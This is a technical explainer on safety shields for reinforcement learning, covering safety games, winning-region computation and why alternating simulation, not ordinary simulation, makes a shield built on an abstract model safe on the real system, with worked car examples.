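# Alternating simulation: when a safety shield built on an abstract game is safe on the real system

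## Shields, safety games and simplified models

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many steps it learns a policy, a rule for picking actions, that collects as much reward as possible. This procedure does not rule out harmful actions, and to explore, the agent has to try actions whose effects it has not yet seen. Designers often subtract reward for accidents, which helps but does not guarantee safety. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, trained controllers for five systems, including a car's cruise control and an industrial oil pump. Heavier penalties made the controllers safer, but not completely safe.

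A shield is a separate component that blocks unsafe actions, both during training and afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning. An engineer computes the shield in advance from a statement of what counts as unsafe and a model of how the environment responds to actions. The computation doesn't use the agent's reward or depend on how the learning algorithm works internally. The engineer also gets a proof that no unsafe state will ever occur.

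The proof, however, applies to the model. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) stress that a shield cannot prevent harm caused by a safety-relevant factor the model omits. Whether a shield is safe on the real system therefore depends on how the model relates to that system. One standard condition on this relation is alternating simulation, a rule for matching the moves of one system with those of the other.

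### Before the choice or after it

Designers place a shield at one of two points in the loop between agent and environment. A pre-shield takes the current state and returns a list of allowed actions, from which the agent picks. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and, if it isn't allowed, replaces it with one that is. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lets the user decide what the replacement should be, for example a fixed braking action or the allowed action the agent rates highest.

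Pre-shields are easy to add where the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several popular algorithms do. Where it doesn't, a post-shield is simpler because it needs no change to the agent. Post-shields also have drawbacks, which Könighofer and colleagues describe. Overwriting the agent's actions can slow down exploration. It can also confuse the agent's learning. If the agent proposed to accelerate and the shield braked instead, the designer has to assign the reward that follows to braking.

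An agent's performance also depends on when the shield is applied. Brorholt and colleagues compared a shield that offered only safe actions throughout training with one that corrected the agent only after training. In their cruise-control task, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. The agent trained under the shield scored 6,912 (lower is better), against 11,371 for the corrected agent when the shield chose replacement actions at random. The researchers explain that an agent trained without the shield may learn an unsafe strategy, which the shield then keeps interrupting.

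The shield's placement does not affect safety. Both kinds of shield use the same list of allowed actions for each state, so both fail if the list is wrong.

### A game against the environment

Working out what belongs on the list requires a model in which an action can have several outcomes. Let a system S consist of a set X of states, a set U of inputs (control theory's word for actions) and a successor map F, which assigns to each state x and input u a set F(x,u) of possible next states. At each step, the controller (here the agent together with its shield) picks an input u, and the environment then picks the next state from F(x,u). The order matters because the controller must choose before it sees the environment's choice.

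*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives a small example in which a car stands on a road divided into numbered cells. The controller chooses how many cells to move, and the environment adds a disturbance of limited size. If the disturbance is at most one cell either way, a car in cell 5 that tries to move two cells forward may land in cell 6, 7 or 8, so F(5,2) = {6, 7, 8}.

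These sets don't include probabilities, so a gust of wind that comes once a year counts the same in F as one that comes every minute. Könighofer and colleagues concede that this worst-case view may be overly conservative, but the resulting guarantee holds whatever the environment does.

An input u is enabled in a state x if the successor set F(x,u) contains at least one state, and unavailable if the set is empty.

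The engineer also fixes a safe set K, the states in which nothing bad has happened yet. A set of states can express many safety requirements if each state holds enough information. Whether a car one metre from a wall is in danger depends on its speed, so position alone is not enough. Cano and colleagues also want to limit acceleration and its rate of change, so they include the last few positions in the state. A set of states can also express rules that extend over time, such as a requirement that a valve stay open for three seconds once it has opened, if the state includes a small counter.

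A system and a safe set K define a safety game. The controller wins if the play stays in K forever and never reaches a state where the controller has no enabled input. Otherwise, the environment wins. The winning region W is the set of states from which the controller can win no matter how the environment plays.

W is usually smaller than K, and a shield is useful because it keeps the system out of states that are in K but not in W. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone on a grid of cells, in a wind from the southwest. A cell right beside a building is in K because the drone has not yet crashed there. But whether the drone flies north or east from that cell, the wind can carry it into the building. The cell is therefore outside W, and the shield has to act at least one move before the drone reaches it.

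### Solving a game by hand

The winning region comes out of a calculation that starts with all safe states and throws out the hopeless ones, round by round. For any set Z of states, define

G(Z) = K ∩ {x : some enabled u has F(x,u) ⊆ Z}.

G(Z) contains the safe states from which the controller has some input that is certain to lead into Z. One such input is enough because the controller chooses it, but the whole set F(x,u) must lie in Z because the environment could pick any state in it.

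The computation starts with Z0 = K and applies G repeatedly, giving Z1 = G(Z0), Z2 = G(Z1) and so on. The sets can only shrink, so in a finite game they stop changing after finitely many rounds. The final set is W, the greatest fixed point of G, which is the largest set Z with G(Z) = Z. The definition requires the greatest fixed point because the empty set is also a fixed point, but a useless one.

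Take a car on a winding road in winter, with five states and two inputs. The table gives the successor sets.

| State | brake | accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| stopped | {stopped} | {slow} |
| slow | {stopped} | {slow, fast} |
| fast | {slow, skidding} | {fast, skidding} |
| skidding | {skidding, off the road} | not enabled |
| off the road | not enabled | not enabled |

The environment includes the slope of the road, which determines how much speed the car gains, and ice, which determines whether the brakes grip. In a skid, the car's traction control cuts the engine, so the accelerate action is unavailable. The safe set K contains every state except "off the road".

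- Z0 = {stopped, slow, fast, skidding}.
- Z1 = {stopped, slow, fast}. The only enabled input in a skid is to brake, and the car may leave the road all the same, so skidding drops out. Fast survives this round, because braking leads to slow or skidding and both are in Z0.
- Z2 = {stopped, slow}. Now fast drops out as well: either input may end in a skid, and skidding is no longer in the set.
- Z3 = {stopped, slow}. From both states, braking leads to stopped. Nothing has changed since the last round, and W = {stopped, slow}.

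*GenSys* (2021), a paper on a solver for games with infinitely many states, proves that the i-th set contains exactly the states from which the controller can stay safe for at least i steps. When the car is fast, the controller can guarantee one more safe step but not two, so fast is in Z1 but not in Z2.

The permissive shield follows directly from W. In each state of the winning region it allows every enabled input whose successors all lie in W:

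- stopped: brake or accelerate
- slow: brake only

The shield forbids accelerating from slow because an accident could be three moves away. The slope might make the car fast, and the ice might then cause the accident. The car therefore creeps forward and stops again, which is the best a shield can safely allow in a worst-case model with this much ice.

Such a shield is correct for the game. Since W = G(W), each state in W has at least one allowed input. All successors under an allowed input are also in W, and W lies inside K, so a play that starts in W and follows the shield can never leave K or get stuck. The shield also blocks no more than it has to, because after a blocked input the environment could move to a state outside W, from which it can force a loss in finitely many steps. For this reason Cano and colleagues call the most permissive winning strategy the minimally interfering shield.

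The word "enabled" in the formula is easy to overlook, but the shield can be unsafe without it. Accelerating is impossible in a skid, so its successor set there is empty, and the empty set is contained in every Z. Without the condition, the skidding state would therefore survive every round, and so would the fast state. The calculation would stop immediately at W = K, and the shield would allow a fast car to accelerate into a skid. Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026), in *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, prevent this by requiring a non-empty successor set in the operator. They also run the iteration on state-input pairs instead of states alone, so it produces the list of allowed inputs along with the winning region.

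Solving a safety game takes little computation by the standards of formal verification. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis partly about shielding, gives a running time proportional to the number of states times the number of inputs. It also restates the classical result that the most permissive winning strategy is unique and depends only on the current state. A finished shield can therefore be a lookup table with one row per state.

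### From the real system to a small model

The five-state car is a heavy simplification. A real car's position, speed, steering angle and the grip of each wheel all vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states, and no one can check them row by row in a table. Even for a bouncing ball, whose state is just a height and a velocity, Brorholt and colleagues divided the state space into grids of about 900,000 and 3.6 million cells. It is also hard to work out exactly which cells can lead to which, and for some nonlinear dynamics no algorithm can do so in every case.

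Even a finite model can have too many states. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. However, much of the information in a state is often irrelevant to safety. A model used to keep the drone away from buildings can omit the air temperature and the delivery address.

Often, nobody has a complete description of the real system. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that shielding methods typically assume the safety-relevant dynamics are known, which is seldom true in practice. Without that knowledge, engineers have to build the model from measurements, simulations or cautious bounds.

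For these reasons, shield designers solve the game on a simplified model. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) describes the usual procedure, which is to replace the real system with a finite one, solve the problem there, and translate the resulting controller into one for the real system. This section follows that paper's numbering of the two systems. The concrete system S1 is the real system, or the detailed description of it on which the shield will run, with states X1, inputs U1 and successor map F1. The abstract game S2 is the small finite model, with states X2, inputs U2 and successor map F2.

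A relation R connects the two systems. It is the set of pairs (x1, x2) in which the abstract state x2 stands for the concrete state x1. For the winter car, the abstract state "slow" might stand for every concrete state in which the car moves at less than 30 kilometres an hour and no wheel is slipping. In the simplest case, the abstract states are cells that partition X1, so each concrete state belongs to exactly one cell. Reissig and colleagues also allow overlapping cells and imprecise measurements, so one concrete state may be related to several abstract states, which is why R is a relation and not simply a function.

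The shield uses R at every step while the system runs. Sensors give information about the concrete state x1, software uses it to find an abstract state x2 related to x1 by R, and the shield looks up x2 in its table. Pranger and Könighofer call this software the translation function and leave it to the user to write. In the simplest case, it copies a few coordinates and ignores the rest. With a coarser model, it has to sort continuous readings into cells.

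One requirement on R is that an abstract state may count as safe only if every concrete state it stands for is safe. Brorholt and colleagues accordingly treat a cell as safe only when it lies entirely inside the safe region. This requirement covers individual states but not moves.

Suppose the engineer had tested the winter car's brakes only on dry asphalt and had written F2(fast, brake) = {slow}. The iteration would then stop at W = {stopped, slow, fast}, and the shield would allow a slow car to accelerate. The proof of safety would be correct for S2, but on ice the real car would skid when it braked from high speed. The shield fails because the real environment has a move with no counterpart in the model, even though the model's labels are accurate. A model can also err on the controller's side, by including an input that the real car cannot carry out. A shield that relies on this input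 as the only remaining way to avoid an unsafe state is also unsafe.

A safety argument therefore needs both a correct solution of the abstract game and a condition on R that ensures every input the abstract shield allows is safe on the real system.

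## Why ordinary simulation is not enough

Simulation is a standard way of comparing a system with a simplified model. It goes back to work by Robin Milner in 1971, long before anyone built shields. The word "ordinary" distinguishes it from alternating simulation.

The definition of ordinary simulation does not distinguish between the two players. A system has a transition from x to x′ if x′ ∈ F(x,u) for at least one input u. A relation R is an ordinary simulation of S1 by S2 if, for every pair (x1, x2) in R and every transition from x1 to some x1′, there is a transition from x2 to some x2′ such that (x1′, x2′) is also in R. If S1 is the real system and S2 is the model, anything that can happen in the real system can then also happen in the model. Swapping S1 and S2 in the definition gives the other direction, in which every transition of the model has a counterpart in the real system.

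Verification engineers mostly want the model to simulate the real system, meaning that the model can copy every step the real system takes. If the real system could crash, the model could crash too, so a model that cannot crash shows that the real system cannot either. De Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan explain in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* that this works for universal properties, which are requirements that every possible run has to meet. They also describe the usual way to build such a model, which is to draw a transition between two abstract states whenever there is at least one transition between the concrete states they represent. This method may draw too many transitions, but that only makes the check more cautious.

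In a safety game, an extra transition in the abstraction makes the shield more cautious only if it belongs to the environment. If the controller gets the extra transition, the shield may rely on it to avoid an unsafe state even though the real system may have no such move.

### An escape route that does not exist

A car is heading for an obstacle, and its controller can brake or steer. What happens next depends on the traffic around it.

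| State | Traffic | brake | steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a car in the next lane | {safe} | {crash} |
| b | a lorry close behind | {crash} | {safe} |
| c | both | {crash} | {crash} |

Once the car is safe or has crashed, it stays that way whatever the input. The safe set K contains every state except "crash".

Suppose the engineer leaves the surrounding traffic out of the model, mistakenly believing that it doesn't matter for safety. The states a, b and c then become a single abstract state A, "obstacle ahead". Using the usual method, the engineer draws one transition from A to Safe, because a and b can reach safety, and another from A to Crash. The engineer then gives the controller a separate input for each transition, "avoid" and "hit", so that F2(A, avoid) = {Safe} and F2(A, hit) = {Crash}. In Safe and Crash, the only input is "stay".

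This merged model simulates the real car because A has a transition for each outcome the car can reach. From a and b the car can reach safe or crash, and from c it can only reach crash. But in the abstract game the controller wins from A by choosing "avoid", so the winning region is {A, Safe}. The shield therefore certifies all three concrete states that A represents, including c, from which a crash is certain.

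De Alfaro and colleagues distinguish may-transitions from must-transitions. A may-transition between two abstract states means that some concrete state behind the first can move to a concrete state behind the second. A must-transition means that every concrete state behind the first can do so. The transition from A to Safe is only a may-transition, because c cannot reach safety, and the mistake is to let the controller rely on it. An engineer can use may-transitions for the environment, but a move the controller relies on has to be a must-transition. Gleizer, Madnani and Mazo (2022), in *A Simpler Alternative*, likewise conclude that "mere simulation notions" are not enough for designing a controller.

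Keeping the real input names would help here. If every real transition under "brake" must be matched by an abstract transition under "brake", and likewise for "steer", then each input must have transitions from A to both Safe and Crash. The winning region shrinks to {Safe}, and the shield no longer certifies c. It no longer certifies a or b either, so it has to slow the car before an obstacle gets this close.

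Matching names is still not enough in general. Suppose the engineer gives c its own abstract state C, with F2(C, brake) = {Crash} and F2(C, steer) = {Safe}, but the real car's steering jams in c, so "steer" is not enabled there. In c, the real car can only brake and crash, and the model contains this transition under the right name. The shield still certifies C because it relies on steering, which the real car cannot do in c.

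### An outcome missing from the model

Simulation in the opposite direction restricts the model to transitions that really occur. This rules out escape routes that don't exist, but the model can still omit a real outcome, as it did for the winter car.

Let the abstract state A represent only the real state a, in which there is a car in the next lane and nothing behind. The road may be icy, so braking can either stop the car or send it sliding into the obstacle, and F1(a, brake) = {safe, crash}. Steering still ends in a crash. The engineer again overlooks the ice and writes F2(A, brake) = {Safe} and F2(A, steer) = {Crash}. The real car can make both transitions in this dry-road model, so it simulates the model. The shield therefore allows braking in A, and the car crashes if the road is icy.

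Engineers can easily make this mistake when they estimate successor sets from a finite number of trials. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that divides a continuous state space into cells and solves a two-player safety game on them. Some of the exact calculations are hard, so the tool approximates them with simulation in the everyday sense, by running the system's model on a computer. A rare outcome that none of the runs produces can be missing from the game.

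Requiring simulation in both directions doesn't help. In the dry-road model, the real slide from a into the obstacle is matched by the transition from A to Crash. That transition occurs under steering, not braking, but ordinary simulation ignores the difference. The same relation R therefore works in both directions, which makes it a bisimulation, the strongest form of ordinary matching, yet the shield built on the model is still unsafe.

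Pola and Tabuada (2007) give a numerical example in *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems*. The system's state is a number between 0 and 2 that depends on the product of a control input, between 1 and 2, and a disturbance, between 0.4 and 1. The abstract model has three states, which stand for the overlapping intervals [0, 0.6], [0.4, 1.6] and [1.4, 2]. The model and the system are approximately bisimilar, meaning that each matches the other if related values may differ by up to 0.6.

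The controller starts at 0 and has to reach the middle or the upper interval in one step. In the model, two inputs achieve this. If the disturbance is 1, both also work on the real system: a control value of 1 takes it to 0.865, and a value of 2 takes it to 1.73. If the disturbance is 0.4, the results are 0.346 and 0.692, so with the value 1 the system does not leave the lowest interval. Of these two values, only 2 works against every disturbance, but the approximate bisimulation does not distinguish them. Pola and Tabuada conclude that engineers cannot use this relation to design controllers for systems with disturbances.

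### Four quantifiers

The repair is to treat the two players differently. A relation R between concrete and abstract states is an alternating simulation if the following holds:

> for every pair (x1, x2) ∈ R and every input u2 enabled in x2,
> there is an input u1 enabled in x1 such that
> every x1′ ∈ F1(x1, u1)
> has some x2′ ∈ F2(x2, u2) with (x1′, x2′) ∈ R.

The condition must hold for every pair and every u2 because the controller in the abstract game may use any of its enabled inputs, and the engineer doesn't know in advance which ones the solved game will allow. Each enabled input therefore needs a real counterpart in every concrete state that x2 stands for.

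*There is an enabled u1.* The real controller needs only one suitable input, which may vary between concrete states and may have a different name from u2. For instance, "avoid" can mean braking in state a and steering in state b. The software that carries out the shield's decision must then be able to distinguish a from b. Reissig and colleagues designed feedback refinement relations for cases where it can't.

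The condition must hold for every x1′ because the environment picks the real successor after the controller has chosen its action. The match therefore has to work for ice as well as for dry asphalt.

Each real outcome x1′ must match at least one outcome x2′ that the model allows for u2. The model may also allow outcomes that never occur. Because the new pair (x1′, x2′) is again in R, the same condition applies at the next step.

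Many papers write the environment's choice as an explicit disturbance instead of a set of successors. *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes two layers of quantification, one over actions and one over disturbances. Their order is essential because the real controller must choose its input before seeing the disturbance. Otherwise, it could brake on dry roads and do something else on ice, and the match would hold for a controller that nobody can build.

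The definition rejects all three faulty models:

- In the merged model, take the pair (c, A) and the input "avoid". In c, both braking and steering lead to crash. The only outcome of "avoid" is Safe, which does not stand for crash, so no real input matches.
- In the model with the jammed steering, take (c, C) and the input "steer". The only enabled real input is "brake", which leads to crash, while the model allows only Safe. The word "enabled" matters here just as it did in the calculation of the winning region. Without it, u1 = steer would pass, because it has no successors in c to check.
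- In the dry-road model, take (a, A) and the input "brake". Real braking can lead to crash, which has no counterpart in F2(A, brake) = {Safe}. Steering leads to crash as well.

The engineer can repair the merged model in at least two ways. One is to give c its own abstract state C, whose only input leads to Crash. Every pair then passes, and the shield certifies a and b but not c. Another is to keep A for all three states and let both "brake" and "steer" lead to {Safe, Crash}. That model also passes, but its shield certifies none of the three states. Alternating simulation guarantees that a shield's permissions are sound, but the shield may still permit very little.

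Ordinary simulation is a special case of alternating simulation. If every input has exactly one successor, the environment has no choices, and the condition requires every transition of the abstract game to have a real counterpart. If the controller has no choices, the condition requires every real transition to have a counterpart in the abstract game. These are the two directions of ordinary simulation. Only the environment's choices remain once a controller is finished, so an engineer verifying it needs only the second direction.

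In *Abstract interpretation of game properties*, Henzinger, Majumdar and colleagues (2000) explain that a sound abstraction must give the controller fewer possibilities than it really has and the environment more. If the weakened controller can win against the strengthened environment, the real controller can win against the real environment. The tool in *AbsSynthe* (2014) follows this principle when solving safety games for digital circuits, so a win for the controller in the abstract game implies a win in the original.

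### Where the definition comes from

Alur, Henzinger and colleagues introduced alternating simulation in 1998, in *Alternating Refinement Relations*. According to de Alfaro and colleagues, other researchers independently arrived at it for turn-based games.

Alur and colleagues wanted to check whether one component of a larger system correctly implements its specification. With the older relations, a component could pass the check by constraining its environment, for example by refusing some of the inputs it should accept. The dry-road model has a similar fault, because the controller's game is easy only when the environment cannot produce ice. Alur and colleagues therefore modeled the environment as a separate player in the system. Their systems can have any number of players, called agents. At each step, every agent chooses a set of possible next states, and the system moves to the one state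 that is in all the chosen sets.

They explain the new relation as a contest between an antagonist, who tries to show that two systems don't match, and a protagonist, who tries to show that they do. In ordinary simulation, the antagonist makes a transition in one system and the protagonist copies it in the other. In alternating simulation, each round has four steps. For a shield, with the contest standing at the pair (x1, x2), they are:

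1. The antagonist picks an input u2 for the abstract controller.
2. The protagonist answers with an input u1 for the real controller.
3. The antagonist picks a real successor x1′ from F1(x1, u1).
4. The protagonist picks an abstract successor x2′ from F2(x2, u2) that carries the same labels as x1′, such as "safe" or "crash".

The antagonist plays the abstract controller and the real environment, while the protagonist plays the real controller and the abstract environment. The protagonist wins if the contest goes on forever and loses if it cannot find a match. At (c, A), the antagonist wins in one round by picking "avoid". The real car crashes whether the protagonist brakes or steers, and the protagonist can only reply with Safe, which does not match a crash.

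A lemma in the same paper extends the match from single steps to whole strategies. If R is an alternating simulation and (x1, x2) is in R, then every strategy of the abstract controller from x2 has a counterpart for the real controller from x1. Every run that can occur under the counterpart matches some run under the abstract strategy, state by state. A strategy that keeps every abstract run safe therefore has a counterpart that keeps every real run safe, provided that R relates safe abstract states only to safe real ones.

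Alur and colleagues also identified exactly which statements carry over from the abstract game to the concrete system. The statements are formulas of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a language for describing what players can enforce. One such formula states that the controller has a strategy that keeps the system safe forever, whatever the environment does. They proved that a finite concrete system matches a finite abstract game in the alternating sense if and only if every formula about only what the controller can enforce that is true of the abstract game is also true of the concrete system. The "only if" part uses the strategy lemma. For the "if" part, they show that when the match fails, the antagonist can win within a fixed number of rounds, and they turn that win into a formula that is true of the abstract game and false of the concrete system. For (c, A), the formula stating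 that the controller can ensure that the next state is not a crash holds in A and fails in c.

A defeat in the abstract game, however, does not prove a defeat in the real system. In the coarse repair of the merged model, for example, the shield treats a and b as lost, although the real car can escape from both. De Alfaro and colleagues developed a richer abstraction that records may- and must-transitions for both players. An engineer can use this one model to prove that a strategy exists or that none does, but the result can also be "unknown".

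### Checking the relation by computer

For two finite systems, a computer can check whether an alternating simulation exists. The method in Alur and colleagues' paper is similar to computing a winning region. It starts with all pairs of states that have the same labels and repeatedly removes pairs that violate the condition until none do. The remaining pairs form the largest alternating simulation between the two systems.

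In the merged model, nine pairs have matching labels: each of a, b, c and safe with A or with Safe, and crash with Crash. The first round removes (c, A) and (c, Safe) because every input in c leads to a crash. It also removes (safe, A) because the controller can force a crash from A by choosing "hit" but cannot force one from safe. The second round removes nothing, and six pairs remain. None of them contains c, so no state of the merged model can represent c, and the engineer has to add a new one.

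The loss of (safe, A) shows that alternating simulation is stricter than a shield needs. A shield could acceptably treat a car that is already safe as one with an obstacle ahead. But alternating simulation preserves everything the controller can enforce, including accidents, so it rejects the pair because of "hit", a move the shield would block anyway. An engineer can delete "hit" from the model so that the pair satisfies the condition.

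Checking for alternating simulation takes time polynomial in the size of the two systems. *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations* (Chatterjee, Chaubal and Kamath, 2012) gives the original method's running time as on the order of (n·m)² steps for n states and m transitions, and reduces it to m². For 1,000 states and 10,000 transitions, the two bounds are 10¹⁴ and 10⁸. The faster method represents the contest between antagonist and protagonist as a graph, in which the antagonist tries to reach a pair of states with different labels and the protagonist tries to avoid all such pairs. Checking whether a model is fit for a safety game therefore means solving another safety game, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. The paper also gives a second algorithm that is as fast but needs less memory, because it never builds the graph.

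Fast checking is also useful for comparing a game with itself. If (x, x′) is in an alternating simulation between a game and itself, every input enabled in x′ has a match in x, so x is at least as good for the controller as x′. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer, 2014) uses such relations to find winning strategies faster and store them more compactly. Gleizer and colleagues use them to delete superfluous states and moves, which in their best case made the game 50 times smaller. The controller can win the reduced game exactly when it can win the original, but the reduced game may contain fewer of the controller's winning moves. A shield built on it can therefore block safe actions that the learning agent might otherwise take.

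Alur and colleagues also studied a more lenient relation, alternating trace containment. The antagonist first fixes a complete strategy for the abstract controller, and the protagonist answers with a complete strategy for the real one. Every real run must then have the same sequence of labels as some abstract run. Alternating simulation implies trace containment, but not the other way round, so more models would satisfy trace containment. However, checking it is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the size of the systems. Alternating simulation, which is checked step by step, takes far less time.

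Whether the step-by-step condition is too strict depends on the purpose. In a 2019 talk, *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement*, Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans argued against using either relation to test software against a specification. A tester sees only inputs and outputs, and they found no reasonable test scenario that corresponds to alternating simulation. They also rejected alternating trace containment, partly because of the order in which the two sides commit to their strategies, and recommended a weaker relation. Their objection has less force for shields, which normally look up a state at every step instead of inferring it from past outputs.

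All these algorithms need a finite description of both systems. A real car has none, so its engineers usually have to build the model so that the condition holds from the start.

### Which way the relation points

Authors write the alternating simulation relation in opposite directions, so readers of the literature should first check which system is which. Gleizer and colleagues describe a relation from the abstract system to the concrete one. Alur and colleagues also put the abstract game first, since in their notation strategies pass from the first system to the second. Reissig and colleagues state the same condition but call it a relation from the concrete system, S1, to the abstract one, S2. De Alfaro and colleagues write the refined system to the left of the order symbol and the abstraction to the right, and warn in a footnote that this reverses a common convention.

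Swapping the roles of the two systems in the definition is dangerous. The definition then requires every real input to have an abstract counterpart and every outcome in the model to have a real one. The merged model, the model with the jammed steering and the dry-road model all pass this reversed test. In c, for example, braking leads to a crash, which "hit" matches, and the test does not require a real counterpart to "avoid".

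The reader can check the formula without relying on its names and arrows. The first "for every" must range over the inputs of the abstract game, and the later "every" must range over the successors of the concrete system.

Definitions also differ in how a run starts. Gleizer and colleagues changed an earlier two-player version by the control theorist Paulo Tabuada so that the environment picks the initial state. Every state in which the concrete system may start therefore needs a related initial state in the abstract game. This suits a shield that cannot control where the car is when someone switches the shield on.

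## What to prove before trusting the shield

An engineer who has shown that R is an alternating simulation has two more things to prove. The definition doesn't specify which states are safe, and a related initial state does not help if the controller has already lost the abstract game there. Let K1 be the safe set of the concrete system, K2 the safe set of the abstract game and W2 the abstract winning region. In total, there are four obligations.

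| Obligation | What has to hold | Fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Every concrete state in which someone may switch the shield on is related to some state in W2. | The shield starts too late to prevent an accident. |
| Safe labels | If (x1, x2) ∈ R and x2 ∈ K2, then x1 ∈ K1. | An abstract state that counts as safe stands for an accident. |
| Controller moves | If (x1, x2) ∈ R, every input u2 enabled in x2 has a counterpart u1 enabled in x1. | The shield relies on an escape route that does not exist. |
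| Environment moves | Every x1′ ∈ F1(x1, u1) has some x2′ ∈ F2(x2, u2) with (x1′, x2′) ∈ R. | The real system does something the model leaves out. |

The rows on controller and environment moves together make up alternating simulation. The same u1 must satisfy both, so the engineer cannot prove them independently. An input u1 that satisfies both *realizes* u2 at the pair (x1, x2).

### Where the shield may start

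If W2 is empty, the start obligation fails everywhere. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, call such a shield unrealizable and report that this often happens, for instance because the requirements contradict each other. In their example, the environment picks an integer x at each step and the controller answers with an integer y. If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1, and if x is 2 or more, the current y must be below x. The controller can satisfy either rule alone, but if the environment plays 1 and then 2, the controller's second y has to be strictly between 1 and 2, and no integer is. Their method searches for short winning sequences like this one, so the engineer can see where the requirements clash.

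If W2 is not empty, the engineer has to look at R⁻¹(W2), the set of concrete states related to at least one winning abstract state. In the repaired model of the car heading for an obstacle, the concrete state c (a car alongside and a lorry behind) has its own abstract state C. The winning region W2 is {A, Safe}, so R⁻¹(W2) = {a, b, safe}. Since c is not in this set, the engineer can't rely on the shield when the system starts in c.

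The obligation comes up again whenever a new shield replaces an old one. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) consider robots that discover obstacles as they move, so the safe set changes. The old shield may take the robot to a state from which the new one cannot guarantee safety. They therefore treat everything the robot cannot yet see as unsafe, and keep the old shield until the winning region of a new one contains the robot's current state.

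### What counts as safe

The obligation on safe labels also applies outside games. *Combining model checking with simulation-based techniques for protocol verification* (2026) states it for ordinary simulation. A property that holds in every reachable state of the abstract machine carries over to the concrete machine if, for every related pair of states, the abstract property implies the concrete one. In *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*, Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024) extend the condition from states to whole runs, requiring that any concrete run that matches an acceptable abstract run also be acceptable.

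Corsi and colleagues follow the same cautious rule for cells as Brorholt and colleagues, but their notation can mislead a programmer reimplementing the method. G stands for the safe states in the problem statement and for the unsafe states in the algorithm. Someone who confused the two could keep every cell that touches the safe set, including cells that lie mostly inside a wall.

### From abstract permissions to real ones

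The solved game lists the allowed abstract inputs for each abstract state, but the shield has to decide about real inputs in real states. It can use the following rule:

> In x1, allow u1 if some x2 ∈ W2 with (x1, x2) ∈ R has an allowed input u2 that u1 realizes.

An abstract input u2 is allowed in x2 if it is enabled there and all its successors lie in W2. In the example, the only allowed input in A is "avoid", which is realized by braking in a and by steering in b. The real shield therefore allows only braking in a and only steering in b, although both states share one row of the abstract table.

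The rule is simpler when both systems use the same inputs. In *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (2010), the concrete controller allows an input whenever some related abstract state allows it.

If the four obligations hold, a play that follows this shield stays in R⁻¹(W2) forever and never gets stuck. The proof is by induction on the number of steps.

1. The play starts in R⁻¹(W2), by the start obligation.
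2. Suppose it has reached a state x1 in R⁻¹(W2). Some related x2 is then in W2, and every state in a winning region has an allowed input. Because R is an alternating simulation, a real input realizes that abstract one, so the shield has at least one action to offer.
3. Let u1 be any action the shield allows in x1, and let x2 and u2 be the abstract state and input that justify it. The environment picks some x1′ from F1(x1, u1). Since u1 realizes u2, x1′ is related to some x2′ in F2(x2, u2). Since u2 is allowed, F2(x2, u2) lies inside W2. So x2′ is in W2, x1′ is in R⁻¹(W2), and the argument applies again at the next step.

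Every state in W2 is in K2, so by the obligation on safe labels every state in R⁻¹(W2) is in K1. The play is therefore safe at each step.

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so the agent's policy can be random or change as it learns.

The proof establishes that the system stays safe and that the shield always allows at least one action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues define these two properties separately, as soundness and realizability, for shields that limit the probability of harm. Proving soundness alone is not enough, because a shield that blocks every action never allows an unsafe one.

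### Why safety needs no memory

At the new state x1′, the proof needs only some related abstract state in W2, which need not be the successor x2′ used in the argument. The shield can therefore discard the previous abstract state and input and look up x1′ afresh.

If the cells overlap, however, a concrete state x1 can be related to both a winning and a losing abstract state. Software that returns only the nearest cell might pick the losing one and find no allowed action, although a neighbouring cell has one. The shield therefore has to search the abstract states related to x1 until it finds a winning one.

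Goals that require progress are different. Suppose a car stands at a stop line, where "wait" leaves it in place and "go" takes it across. The engineer's model divides the stop into two abstract states, Arrived and Waited. The only input in Arrived is "wait", which leads to Waited, and the only input in Waited is "go", which leads to Across. R relates the concrete state at the line to both Arrived and Waited, and it is an alternating simulation.

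In the abstract game, the controller crosses in two steps. A real controller that looks up its state afresh at each step may find Arrived every time and wait forever, which is safe but never gets it across. To follow the abstract strategy, it has to remember that it has already waited.

In the general method described by Calbert and colleagues, the controller stores the current abstract state and input. After each step, it picks an abstract successor of that pair that is related to the new concrete state. In their example, which has two overlapping cells, a controller with this memory reaches the goal in at most three steps. A controller without it may need four, because it has to allow for either cell.

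The difference disappears if each concrete state belongs to exactly one cell. *Memoryless concretization relation* (2024) proves that the translation then needs no memory of its own, whatever the goal.

### What a single shield needs

The strategy lemma of Alur and colleagues covers every abstract controller, so the same alternating simulation can justify more than one shield. Calbert and colleagues prove a converse, which was previously known for feedback refinement relations. If a fixed scheme for translating controllers works for every abstract controller, the corresponding relation must hold.

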